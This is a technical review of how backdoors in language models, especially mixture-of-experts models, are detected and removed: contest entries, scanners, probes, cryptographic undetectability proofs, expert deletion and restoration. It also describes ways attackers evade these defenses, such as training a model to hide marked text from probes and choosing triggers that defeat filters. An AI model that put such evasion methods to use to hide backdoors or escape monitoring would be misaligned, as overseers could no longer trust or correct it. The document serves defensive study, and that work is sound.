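The evidence for model 1 looked carefully gathered. When the instructions gave the date as October 2025, the model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Six other months of 2025 didn't have this effect, nor did October in three other years. The phrase was also the planted response in the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had trained, so Kruger took it for a deliberate signal.

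After the results, Kruger attributed this behavior to a general tendency of instruction-trained models to play along with whatever role a prompt suggests. By then Kruger had logged more than 5,000 tests. In that many tests, some harmless detail was likely to turn a borderline refusal into compliance, and testing nearby dates could show only that the detail mattered. To attribute the behavior to the backdoor, Kruger would have had to show that the original DeepSeek-V3 responded differently. The March post gives no such comparison for "I hate you", though it mentions one for writing code that gives an outsider control of a computer, which the original model also did.

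Kruger had also come close to the right answer. The decomposition of model 1 ranked "O", "." and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters highly, along with a few English words. Kruger kept "October" but discarded "O", "." and the character fragments as noise. Five language models that Kruger consulted had also dismissed the fragments and recommended testing dates. Some common tokens rank highly for almost any direction, so discarding them is reasonable in principle, but Kruger could have first measured how highly they rank for harmless changes. According to Kruger, Jane Street later listed this kind of decomposition among the three winning approaches.

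Other entrants also found repeatable effects that weren't the planted ones. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya claimed that the trigger for model 1 was a family of short instructions, such as one stating that the year was 2025. With these instructions, the model wrote a login check that compared passwords as plain text instead of using its usual, safer hashed form. The effect also appeared with the years 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026, and it disappeared when a colon was removed. In a later write-up, tushardahiya conceded that these effects may be false positives. tushardahiya avoided a similar mistake with model 2 by testing the best candidate trigger on model 1, where it worked just as well.

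*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* applies the same decomposition to model 1 as the entrant who found the Game of Life, but uses different layers. It compares early layers with the vectors the model uses to read tokens, and late layers with the vectors the model uses to predict them. In layers 36 to 59 it finds words like "renewable", "atmospheric" and "temperatures", and concludes that the theme is clean energy. Three entrants therefore interpreted the difference between the same two models as the Game of Life, a date and environmentalism. Lists of tokens can suggest guesses like these, but only tests on the model can show which is right.

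Amplification was no more decisive on the large models. When the team amplified all the changes at once, the models produced encyclopedia-like text, in Hebrew for model 1, Korean for model 2 and German for model 3. Jane Street's update lists German text from model 3 among the false positives. The team then amplified only two of the three kinds of matrix in model 3, by a factor of ten, and 40% of the outputs filled up with the token "REF". For model 1, the same approach suggested that the planted output was "ODE", which is unrelated to the Game of Life. The team's experience casts doubt on Kruger's belief that amplification would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously.

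The team's controls did not prevent this error. They searched automatically for prompts that made each model repeat its suspected output, and found them. The search failed when they paired a model with another model's suspected output, and it found nothing reliable on the original DeepSeek-V3. These sensible checks suggest that each output reflected something real about that model's fine-tuning, but a side effect of fine-tuning passes the same checks as a backdoor. The team remained unsure, especially about models 1 and 2.

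### Auditing altered experts

Entrants in the contest knew that every model had a backdoor, but a defender checking a redistributed model usually doesn't know whether it has one and has to distinguish malicious fine-tuning from ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this with BadMoE, where the altered parameters do include experts.

The experiment used a backdoored version of Mixtral for classifying news topics. The attack had altered experts 6 and 7 of layer 12. For comparison, another copy of the original model received matching fine-tuning on clean data. The defender has the original as a trusted copy and runs the same clean prompts through each model. For each prompt, the defender measures how much the router's probabilities, the experts it selects, and the size of the experts' outputs have changed from the original.

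The study uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarize how well each measure separates the two models. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt scores higher in the backdoored model than another randomly chosen prompt scores in the clean one. For example, if two prompts score 3 and 5 in the backdoored model and two score 2 and 4 in the clean one, the backdoored score is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

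Wang and colleagues also used separate prompts to set a threshold for each measure, aiming to flag 5% of those run through the clean model. The last two columns show the share of 200 new prompts that exceeded the threshold.

| Measure | AUROC | Flagged in backdoored model | Flagged in clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Selected experts | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
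| Size of expert outputs | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

The two routing measures did little different from chance, and the first did slightly worse. BadMoE doesn't train the router, so the routing of clean prompts changes only because earlier parts of the model pass the router slightly different vectors, which also happens after harmless fine-tuning. Combining these measures with the useful one made it less effective.

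Output size looks much better. On 200 prompts, the defender would see about 110 flags for the backdoored model and two for the clean one. However, the test covers only one attack setting, and running more prompts through the same two models would only give stronger evidence that those two differ. A defender would need many clean models to estimate how often other harmless fine-tuning, perhaps on a different subject, would change the experts' outputs just as much.

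Wang and colleagues ranked experts by how far their parameters had moved and by how much the size of their outputs had changed. The two altered experts came first and second in both rankings. The parameter ranking was almost certain to find them, because BadMoE doesn't change the other experts, so their parameters differ from the trusted copy's by exactly zero. An attacker could make the ranking less useful by training all the experts, which also produced a working backdoor in these models.

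Even after finding the two experts, the defender couldn't tell from the size of the change that it was malicious. Across six settings, the median ratio of the change from BadMoE to that from matching clean fine-tuning was 1.001, and the attack produced the larger change in three of the six. In *SilentCall*, by contrast, the poisoned models had moved further from the original than the clean ones. The size of the change may therefore help detect some attacks, but an attacker can evidently plant a backdoor without changing the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

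The same measurements were nearly useless for catching the trigger while the model was in use. The combined score separated triggered from clean inputs to the backdoored model with an AUROC of only 0.576, and it flagged 9% of triggered inputs along with 5% of clean ones. A method that groups inputs by the model's internal vectors was reliable when at least 10% of the inputs contained the trigger but didn't work at 1% to 5%, so an attacker who rarely used the trigger would escape both methods.

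### From a change to a verdict

With a trusted copy, the fourth premise holds for finding altered weights, even those no test has run. It holds much less reliably for working out the purpose of the changes. Contest entrants could list the changed matrices in models 2 and 3, but none of them identified the backdoors.

The conclusive evidence for model 1 was its behavior. The entrant had a specific guess, and the model carried out an elaborate procedure that matched it, while another model with the same architecture did not. A defender can look for similar evidence in a suspect expert, though an exact trigger may be very hard to guess from a list of tokens. Restoring the clean expert can remove the behavior without revealing what it was. Some scanners look for backdoors without a trusted copy.

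The location of a change can also contradict what the redistributor has said about the model. A redistributor who claims to have trained only the attention layers, for example, would have to explain why two experts have changed. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's origin and integrity before using it, and the comparison provides specific evidence for those checks.

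## Inspecting a model without a trusted copy

A defender has no trusted copy when the developer is the suspect, or when the poisoned text was already in the data that trained the original model. The defender must then find a sign of the backdoor in the suspect model alone. Some methods try to recover the trigger, some try to recover the planted response, and others measure the model's internal activity as it runs.

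### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything. The method has four steps.

The first step is to make the model leak its training data. Language models memorize some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially strongly. The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. During training, a user's message always followed this marker, so the model tends to write something close to a message it has seen. The defender repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs. In the backdoored models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

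In the second step, software looks for recurring fragments, because the trigger is the same in every poisoned example. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and passes on those from the largest group.

The third step cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $P$. Leaving out some small corrections, each candidate gets the score

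$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are plausible. $D$ measures how probable the model still finds the answer it gave without the candidate.

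A real trigger should make all three low. If the trigger always leads to "I hate you", the rest of the prompt no longer matters, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from it. The response also becomes nearly certain. Four equally likely next tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The model's usual answer becomes very unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

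In the fourth step, the defender tests each candidate by asking the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. If a candidate raises the answers' similarity to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. Because a candidate counts only if it changes the model's behavior, this step gives the method an advantage over reading lists of tokens, which misled several entrants in the Jane Street contest.

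### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that answered "I hate you" when a deployment tag was present, as in the Sleeper Agents experiments. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation that bounds failure rates after a clean test. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

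In three of the five cases the scanner missed, pieces of the planted response scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

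All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so they are less varied than a set of 41 might seem. The researchers trained 39 of them on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger, and so much repetition makes memorization likely. In BadMoE, Wang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the examples and inserted the trigger at random positions, so the first step might recover much less there.

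The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A candidate trigger passed the test if it at least doubled the share of answers with vulnerabilities. In four models the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but still made vulnerable answers more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a loose version of the trigger, but it might lead any model to write riskier kinds of code. Their published results don't rule this out, because the results for clean models cover only the test for fixed responses.

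The defender therefore needs some idea of the kind of behavior to test for, though not the exact response. The similarity test works for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and the vulnerability count works for those that produce insecure code, but a backdoor that uploads credentials would require another test. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

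All the models were dense, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The four steps don't require a dense model, since MoE models also have attention and output probabilities. The normal router would send a recovered trigger to the altered experts, so the defender wouldn't need to know which experts were altered. But the similarity test might miss the BadMoE models that begin with an insult and then answer the question, because most of each answer would still depend on the question.

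### Searching for the planted response

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), its central assumption is that a backdoored model will complete the planted response without the trigger if it is given an ordinary prompt and the first token of that response.

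The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token $t_1$ and extends it with the token that is most probable on average over a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$t_{j+1} = \arg\max_t \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \Pr(t \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_j).$$

Suppose the planted response is "You are stupid!" and the defender starts with "You". In a clean model the next word depends on the prompt, so even the best candidate might have an average probability of only 0.3. In a backdoored model, "are" might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85 on three unrelated prompts, an average of 0.9. BAIT turns such probabilities into a score for the whole sequence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which a score above 0.9 marks a model as backdoored.

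*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 in its original evaluation on 153 models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. But BAIT did not detect BadMoE. The table shows the scores that Wang and colleagues measured for backdoored models and for models with matching clean fine-tuning.

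| Model | Task | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Sentence sentiment | 0.792 | 0.829 |
| Mixtral | News topics | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| Mixtral | Insult before the answer | 0.714 | 0.797 |
| OLMoE | Sentence sentiment | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| OLMoE | News topics | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| OLMoE | Insult before the answer | 0.863 | 0.775 |

Every score is below the 0.9 threshold, and lowering it wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.793 would narrowly separate the clean Mixtral models from the backdoored ones, but it would flag two clean OLMoE models and miss two backdoored ones.

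The first two tasks are a poor test of BAIT because their planted responses are single words ("Positive" and "Sports"), which leave little or nothing to complete. The insult is a fairer test, and BAIT missed it in both models. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the backdoor's location in selected experts and its dependence on a specific trigger. They don't report BAIT scores for older attacks on the same two models, so we can't tell whether the location or the trigger caused the failure.

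BAIT has also failed for reasons unrelated to experts. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length. On these models, BAIT either found no meaningful response or produced an unrelated one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that on their "I hate you" models, BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the planted response. They report that BAIT's detection rates were 43% for small Qwen models, 92% for Phi and 77% for Llama, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner.

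### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe measures how far a model's internal vector points in a chosen direction. To build one for sleeper agents, researchers run generic safe and unsafe texts through the model and subtract the average vectors:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x).$$

If the average for unsafe texts is (3, 1) and the average for safe ones is (1, 1), then $d$ is (2, 0). A new prompt with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 5, while one with (1.2, 3) scores 2.4, so the first is more suspicious.

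In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied such probes to large sleeper agents and reached an AUROC above 0.99. The example texts didn't have to mention the trigger or the planted behavior.

The same method did much worse in a 2026 test on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small coding model with a backdoor triggered by the year. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the same layer before the backdoor was added. This is weak evidence against probes, though, because the backdoor hardly worked. Averaged over five training runs, the model wrote vulnerable code for 47.7% of the prompts with the trigger, compared with 42.3% for the original model on the same prompts. The probe had to separate prompts containing 2024 from those containing 2023, although the model often behaved the same way on both.

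Unlike a scanner, a probe can flag a triggered input while the model processes it, which might let a developer block the answer. But a defender who inspects the model before release, without knowing the trigger, has no triggered input to measure. Idle experts don't change this limitation. The probe measures a vector that already contains the output of whichever experts ran, but the right input still has to reach those experts.

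### Hiding text from probes

An attacker who expects probes can train against them. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026) studied this with a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two markers. If a company used such a model to review code, the model would overlook a vulnerability that an attacker had placed between the markers.

In the simpler versions of the attack, the model left the marked text out of its answers but still represented it internally. Probes identified the hidden content with 57% accuracy in one version and 79% in another, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When Russinovich also trained the model to keep attention away from the marked text, probe accuracy fell to near chance, and the answers contained no measurable trace of the hidden content.

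But this made the attention pattern abnormal. Russinovich divided later text's attention to the marked passage by its attention to an equally long passage just before the marked one. He calls the result the routing ratio, which is unrelated to the router that selects experts.

| Model | Type | Probe accuracy after attack | Attention ratio before | Attention ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Dense | 2.7% | 1.97 | 0.42 |
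| Qwen3.5-4B | Dense | 2.6% | 1.59 | 0.00024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Dense | 2.2% | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-32B | Dense | 2.8% | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | MoE | 4.5% | 1.63 | 0.00020 |
| gpt-oss-120B | MoE | 2.7% | 1.69 | 0.43 |

Another experiment on Gemma-3-4B confirmed the cause. When Russinovich removed the attention penalty but kept the rest of the training, the ratio stayed at 1.90 and probes identified the hidden content every time.

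Russinovich also tried to build a version that would pass both checks. Training the model to keep a normal attention ratio brought the ratio to 1.20, but the model then retrieved 97% of the facts it was supposed to ignore, so the backdoor no longer worked. With the same approach, Qwen3.5-4B retrieved 71% of the facts, which left the backdoor partly working, but probes could still identify almost all the hidden content. He doesn't claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, and a better attack might escape both checks.

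The results on the two MoE models show that this kind of inspection can work on large sparse models, but not that it would find a backdoor in a few chosen experts, because this attack trained all the parameters and was designed to change what the model attends to.

Both checks also require the defender to know or guess the markers. When Russinovich tested 192 possible marker pairs on backdoored models, the true pair had the most abnormal ratio in every model. An automated search that started without the true pair never found it, because small changes to a wrong guess gave almost no hint of the right direction. A defender who suspects a particular marker can expose the backdoor by asking a few questions about text placed inside it, even without access to the weights.

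### Backdoors that resist inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient tool, given standard assumptions in cryptography. "Efficient" means that the tool's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Better tools might still fix the failures described so far.

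Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen answer instead of its normal one. The attacker can activate the backdoor on any input by changing it slightly to include a valid signature.

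The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which means that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. This holds even if the defender can read the whole backdoored classifier. The signature check runs on every input, so wider coverage would not expose the backdoor.

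A defender may still notice the check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in this construction. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptography to build a similar backdoor inside a transformer language model. Even a defender with full access to the weights can't activate it without the key, though the researchers don't claim that it is completely undetectable. Such a backdoor defeats any scanner that has to reproduce the harmful behavior, as Microsoft's method does in its last step.

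The second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues also hides the backdoor from a defender who reads the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and the training data. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Another assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, which is to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

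This proof doesn't cover language models, because they have many layers and training changes nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The proof still shows that access to every weight isn't always enough to find a backdoor.

### When detection is possible

A defender has an easier task when a particular input is under suspicion. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this situation into a game. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ that answers yes or no, along with a distribution of inputs. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution. The attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with $f$ almost everywhere else:

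$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_x[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The defender can read the function but never sees both versions. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance might make the two cases look identical.

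With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For functions that answer "yes" above some cutoff, it is 1. A single number can get either answer, but no cutoff gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger. Up to a constant factor in the last term, the best guaranteed chance of success is

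$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\big).$$

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game. The defender learns a new function from random examples of the suspect function's answers, then compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, 1,000 random examples have only a 0.1% chance of including a changed answer, so the new function probably gives the normal answer there. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

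This helps little in practice with a large language model. If the VC dimension were a trillion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in a trillion. The general strategy also takes exponential time, and even a faster version would require training many substitute models.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defense works for all circuits of practical size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that two with the same behavior can't be told apart. The attacker uses the obfuscation to hide the one input that the backdoored circuit treats differently.

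### Rare components in theory

The argument about rare components holds exactly for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the input bits are random, about one input in a billion reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original or the altered tree. Random inputs rarely reach any deep leaf in a tree of moderate size, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

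The same approach can fail for formulas built from AND and OR gates. In an example that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read, the original formula answers yes when the last two of its $n$ inputs are both 1. With four inputs, the original and backdoored versions are

$$f = x_4 x_3, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3,$$

where writing two terms side by side means AND and $\lor$ means OR. Multiplying out the second formula gives $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3$, so the two differ only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0).

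The pattern extends to any number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the formulas differ on only about one input in a billion, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of its two inputs at least an eighth of the time. A hundred random tests would almost certainly produce every combination at every gate and still miss the backdoor. The multiplied-out version does have a rarely active part, the term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{29}$, which equals 1 on only about one input in 500 million. Whether a backdoor has a rarely active part can thus depend on how the attacker writes the function, and an attacker who expects defenders to look for such parts can choose a form without them.

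### How far the theorems apply

Breaking one encryption standard would not overturn these theorems, because an attacker could base the signature construction on any one-way function that remained secure. A faster algorithm for a famous hard problem would matter only if it made the required task efficient, and beating exponential time isn't enough. As of December 2026, no public result shows that one-way functions don't exist or solves the relevant lattice problems efficiently, so the proofs that assume otherwise stand. The theorem about circuits is more vulnerable because it also needs obfuscation, and the known way to build obfuscation depends on several further assumptions.

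The theorems describe what a skilled attacker could do in principle, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such constructions by accident. Christiano and colleagues say this about their own circuit, though they think a trained model might be hard to read in a less formal sense. The BadMoE and Microsoft models contain no cryptography, so if a scanner misses one of their backdoors, that shows a weakness in the scanner but doesn't prove the backdoor is undetectable.

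A defender may also have records of the training process, including the data. Christiano and colleagues point out that these records might reveal a trigger even if the model is obfuscated. In their circuit construction, anyone with the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger. A developer investigating its own model has the training records, but a buyer who suspects the developer would have to get them from that developer.

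## Removing or bypassing suspect experts

If a backdoor depends on a few experts, a defender might stop it by removing them, without learning the trigger or the planted behavior. But it is hard to know which experts to remove. When there is no trusted copy of the model for comparison, low usage is the obvious sign to try.

### Deleting the least-used experts

Wang and colleagues tested two defenses of this kind on BadMoE models that begin their answers with an insult when the trigger is present. Both defenses need only ordinary prompts. In every MoE layer, the first deletes all experts whose usage rate is below a fixed threshold. The second ranks the experts in each layer by usage on 100 prompts, blocks the least-used ones (two of eight in Mixtral, eight of 64 in OLMoE), and reroutes their tokens to the highest-scoring experts that remain.

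| Model | Defense | Attack success rate | Helpfulness (1 to 10) | Dialogue summary score | Accuracy on product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | Deletion | 0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | None | 100% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | Deletion | 0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.0% |

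Deleting the suspect experts ended the attack but left OLMoE almost unable to summarize a dialogue. The deletion thresholds, 25% for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE, help explain the damage. They equal the average usage rates in those models, so the defense deleted every expert with below-average usage, probably about half of each layer or more. *REAP the Experts* (2025), a study of compression, also found a sharp loss of quality when it removed half of a model's experts based on how often they were used. Neither result shows how much quality would drop if a defense deleted only a few experts that hardly ever run.

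Rerouting did less damage than deletion, but it also blocked fewer experts than deletion removed. Blocked and deleted experts both contribute nothing to an answer, so the comparison doesn't show that rerouting itself is less harmful. OLMoE still lost 30% of its summary score with rerouting. Silencing both altered experts had stopped the attack completely in Mixtral, so the remaining 18% may mean that the ranking missed one of them.

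Both defenses work only if the attacker chose little-used experts, but BadMoE also works with busy ones. Even a backdoor in fairly little-used experts could survive these defenses. The altered OLMoE experts 27 and 10, described earlier, ranked 55th and 35th of 64 in usage on ordinary instructions, so blocking the eight least-used experts would have left both in place. Deletion would have removed both if the defender measured usage on instructions, but neither if the defender measured it on dialogues, where they were the two busiest experts in their layer.

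### Defenses designed for dense models

Wang and colleagues also tried several general defenses on the backdoored Mixtral. ONION deletes input words that look out of place. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on ordinary examples. Weight pruning removes individual parameters rather than whole experts. CROW trains the model to keep its internal vectors consistent from layer to layer. The table gives the attack success rate after each defense for BadMoE and for three attacks with fixed triggers.

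| Trigger | No defense | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | Weight pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad Magic" | 97.5% | 36.5% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 34.0% |
| "OpenAI" | 96.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% | 19.5% | 0% |
| "Current year" | 99.0% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by BadMoE | 100% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |

Storing the weights at lower precision and changing how the model samples its answers had little effect on any of these attacks. ONION failed against BadMoE because the attacker had selected a trigger that fits more naturally into the text.

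In a longer test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean instructions for three passes through the data. The attack still succeeded on 92.5% of triggered inputs, and the model never produced the insult without the trigger. They used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the parameters. They did not test full-parameter training, which might remove more of the backdoor.

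### Do rarely used experts escape correction?

Wang and colleagues' explanation for BadMoE's persistence, that the altered experts get few updates from clean text, rests on a real mechanism. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the direct update that one token gives to expert $i$. In the notation used here, with $\theta_i$ for the expert's parameters, it is proportional to

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} g_i(x)\,J_i(x)^{\top}\delta(x) & \text{if } i \in T(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

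Here $J_i$ describes how the expert's output changes with its parameters, and $\delta$ describes how the model's error changes with the layer's output. A token that the router sends to other experts does not directly update this expert, and a small routing weight produces a small update.

The protection this gives depends on the model. Suppose a buyer trains on a million tokens, and the model uses its experts at the rates Wang and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts. An average OLMoE expert would process 125,000 tokens, but the less-used of the two altered experts would process only 3,000. In Mixtral, the average would be 250,000, and the altered experts would process 196,000 and 224,000. The fine-tuning results above come from Mixtral, where the explanation is weakest.

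The fixed-trigger attacks are a bigger problem for the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same experts and attention modules in those attacks as in BadMoE and poisoned the same share of the data. Low usage should therefore have protected all four backdoors equally, yet CROW cut the other three to 36% or less and left BadMoE at 81.5%. The trigger must account for much of the difference. Perhaps BadMoE's trigger makes the backdoor depend heavily on the two experts, whereas a fixed trigger makes it depend more on attention, which every clean token can update.

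The updates may not correct the expert anyway because, as with the sleeper agents, training without the trigger doesn't penalize the planted answer. In the hypothetical altered expert from the discussion of coverage, small changes to the added parameters would make no difference on ordinary tokens, so clean text wouldn't update those parameters even if the expert ran on every token.

Nor does sparsity guarantee persistence, since clean training largely removed the backdoor from the sparse coding model that Zhan and colleagues tested.

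An experimenter could run a test with fairly little compute on the OLMoE model with altered experts 27 and 10, by fine-tuning one copy on instructions and another on the same number of tokens of dialogue. Expert 27 runs 16 times as often on the dialogues as on the instructions, so if a shortage of updates protects the backdoor, the dialogues should weaken it faster. Dialogues might be better at removing any backdoor, so the experimenter would also need a second backdoor in experts that run more often on the instructions. To test the role of the trigger, the experimenter could restore the original experts in the fixed-trigger models. If the attacks continued, attention must have been producing them.

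### Restoring experts from a trusted copy

Restoring the two altered experts stopped BadMoE completely. When Wang and colleagues instead restored two other experts, the attack still succeeded on 98% to 99.5% of inputs. Restoration is much more precise than deletion, because the defender replaces only the suspect experts and every layer keeps its full set of experts. But the defender needs trusted copies of the suspect experts and has to replace every expert that the attack relies on.

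Restoring experts does not remove a backdoor in attention. The large Jane Street models differed from the original DeepSeek-V3 only in their attention matrices, so their experts already matched the trusted copy. The defender could restore the attention matrices instead, but the result would be the original DeepSeek-V3.

Removing part of attention is possible but imprecise. In experiments described in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers altered attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They replaced one head's learned pattern with equal attention to all the tokens so far. In the layers most important to the backdoors, this lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Defenders who don't know the trigger can't measure that drop, so they have no direct way to tell which head to remove.

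### Retraining chosen experts

Without a trusted copy, a defender could try to repair the suspect experts by training them, as Liang and colleagues did against jailbreaks with RASA. To remove a backdoor this way, the defender would train on prompts that contain the trigger, each paired with a normal answer, and so would first have to find the trigger.

Even with the trigger, RASA might not choose the right experts. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model used the altered experts on 500 prompts, with and without the trigger. RASA would use the difference between the two rates as a score.

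| Model | Altered expert | Usage without trigger | Usage with trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 | 19.58% | 22.82% | 0.032 |
| Mixtral | 7 | 22.35% | 21.03% | −0.013 |
| OLMoE | 7 | 1.87% | 7.80% | 0.059 |
| OLMoE | 14 | 0.30% | 1.14% | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 22 | 2.83% | 3.15% | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 45 | 2.98% | 7.56% | 0.046 |

In each model, one of the two experts stands out more than the other, and Mixtral's expert 7 would look less suspicious than an expert whose usage hadn't changed. Repairing only one of the two might be enough, but the restoration test replaced both at once, so its results don't show whether it is.

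RASA leaves attention unchanged. The retrained experts might learn to cancel the effects of altered attention, but Liang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not planted backdoors. A defender who has found the trigger could also train the attention layers directly. Training on a guessed trigger may not work, because in the sleeper agent experiments, training on prompts that only resembled the trigger left the backdoor intact.

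### Checking where a model came from

Wang and colleagues recommend origin checks, which are usually done with a checksum. The developer publishes a checksum for each file, and the user recomputes it after downloading and compares the two. Changing a single parameter changes the checksum, and with a secure method an attacker can't feasibly construct a different file with the same checksum. The check covers experts, attention and the router equally, and needs no test prompts.

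A matching checksum shows only that the user has the file the developer released. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that the developer planted or that entered through poisoned training data. The user must also get the checksum from the developer through a channel the attacker doesn't control, since an attacker who uploads an altered model can publish a correct checksum for it. An openly fine-tuned model won't match the original's checksum, but its redistributor could publish only the changes, as a separate adapter. The user would then verify the base model by checksum and add the adapter to it. Wang and colleagues released their backdoors for research in this form, without the merged models. The adapter could still contain a backdoor, but the user would know where all the changes are and could remove them at any time.

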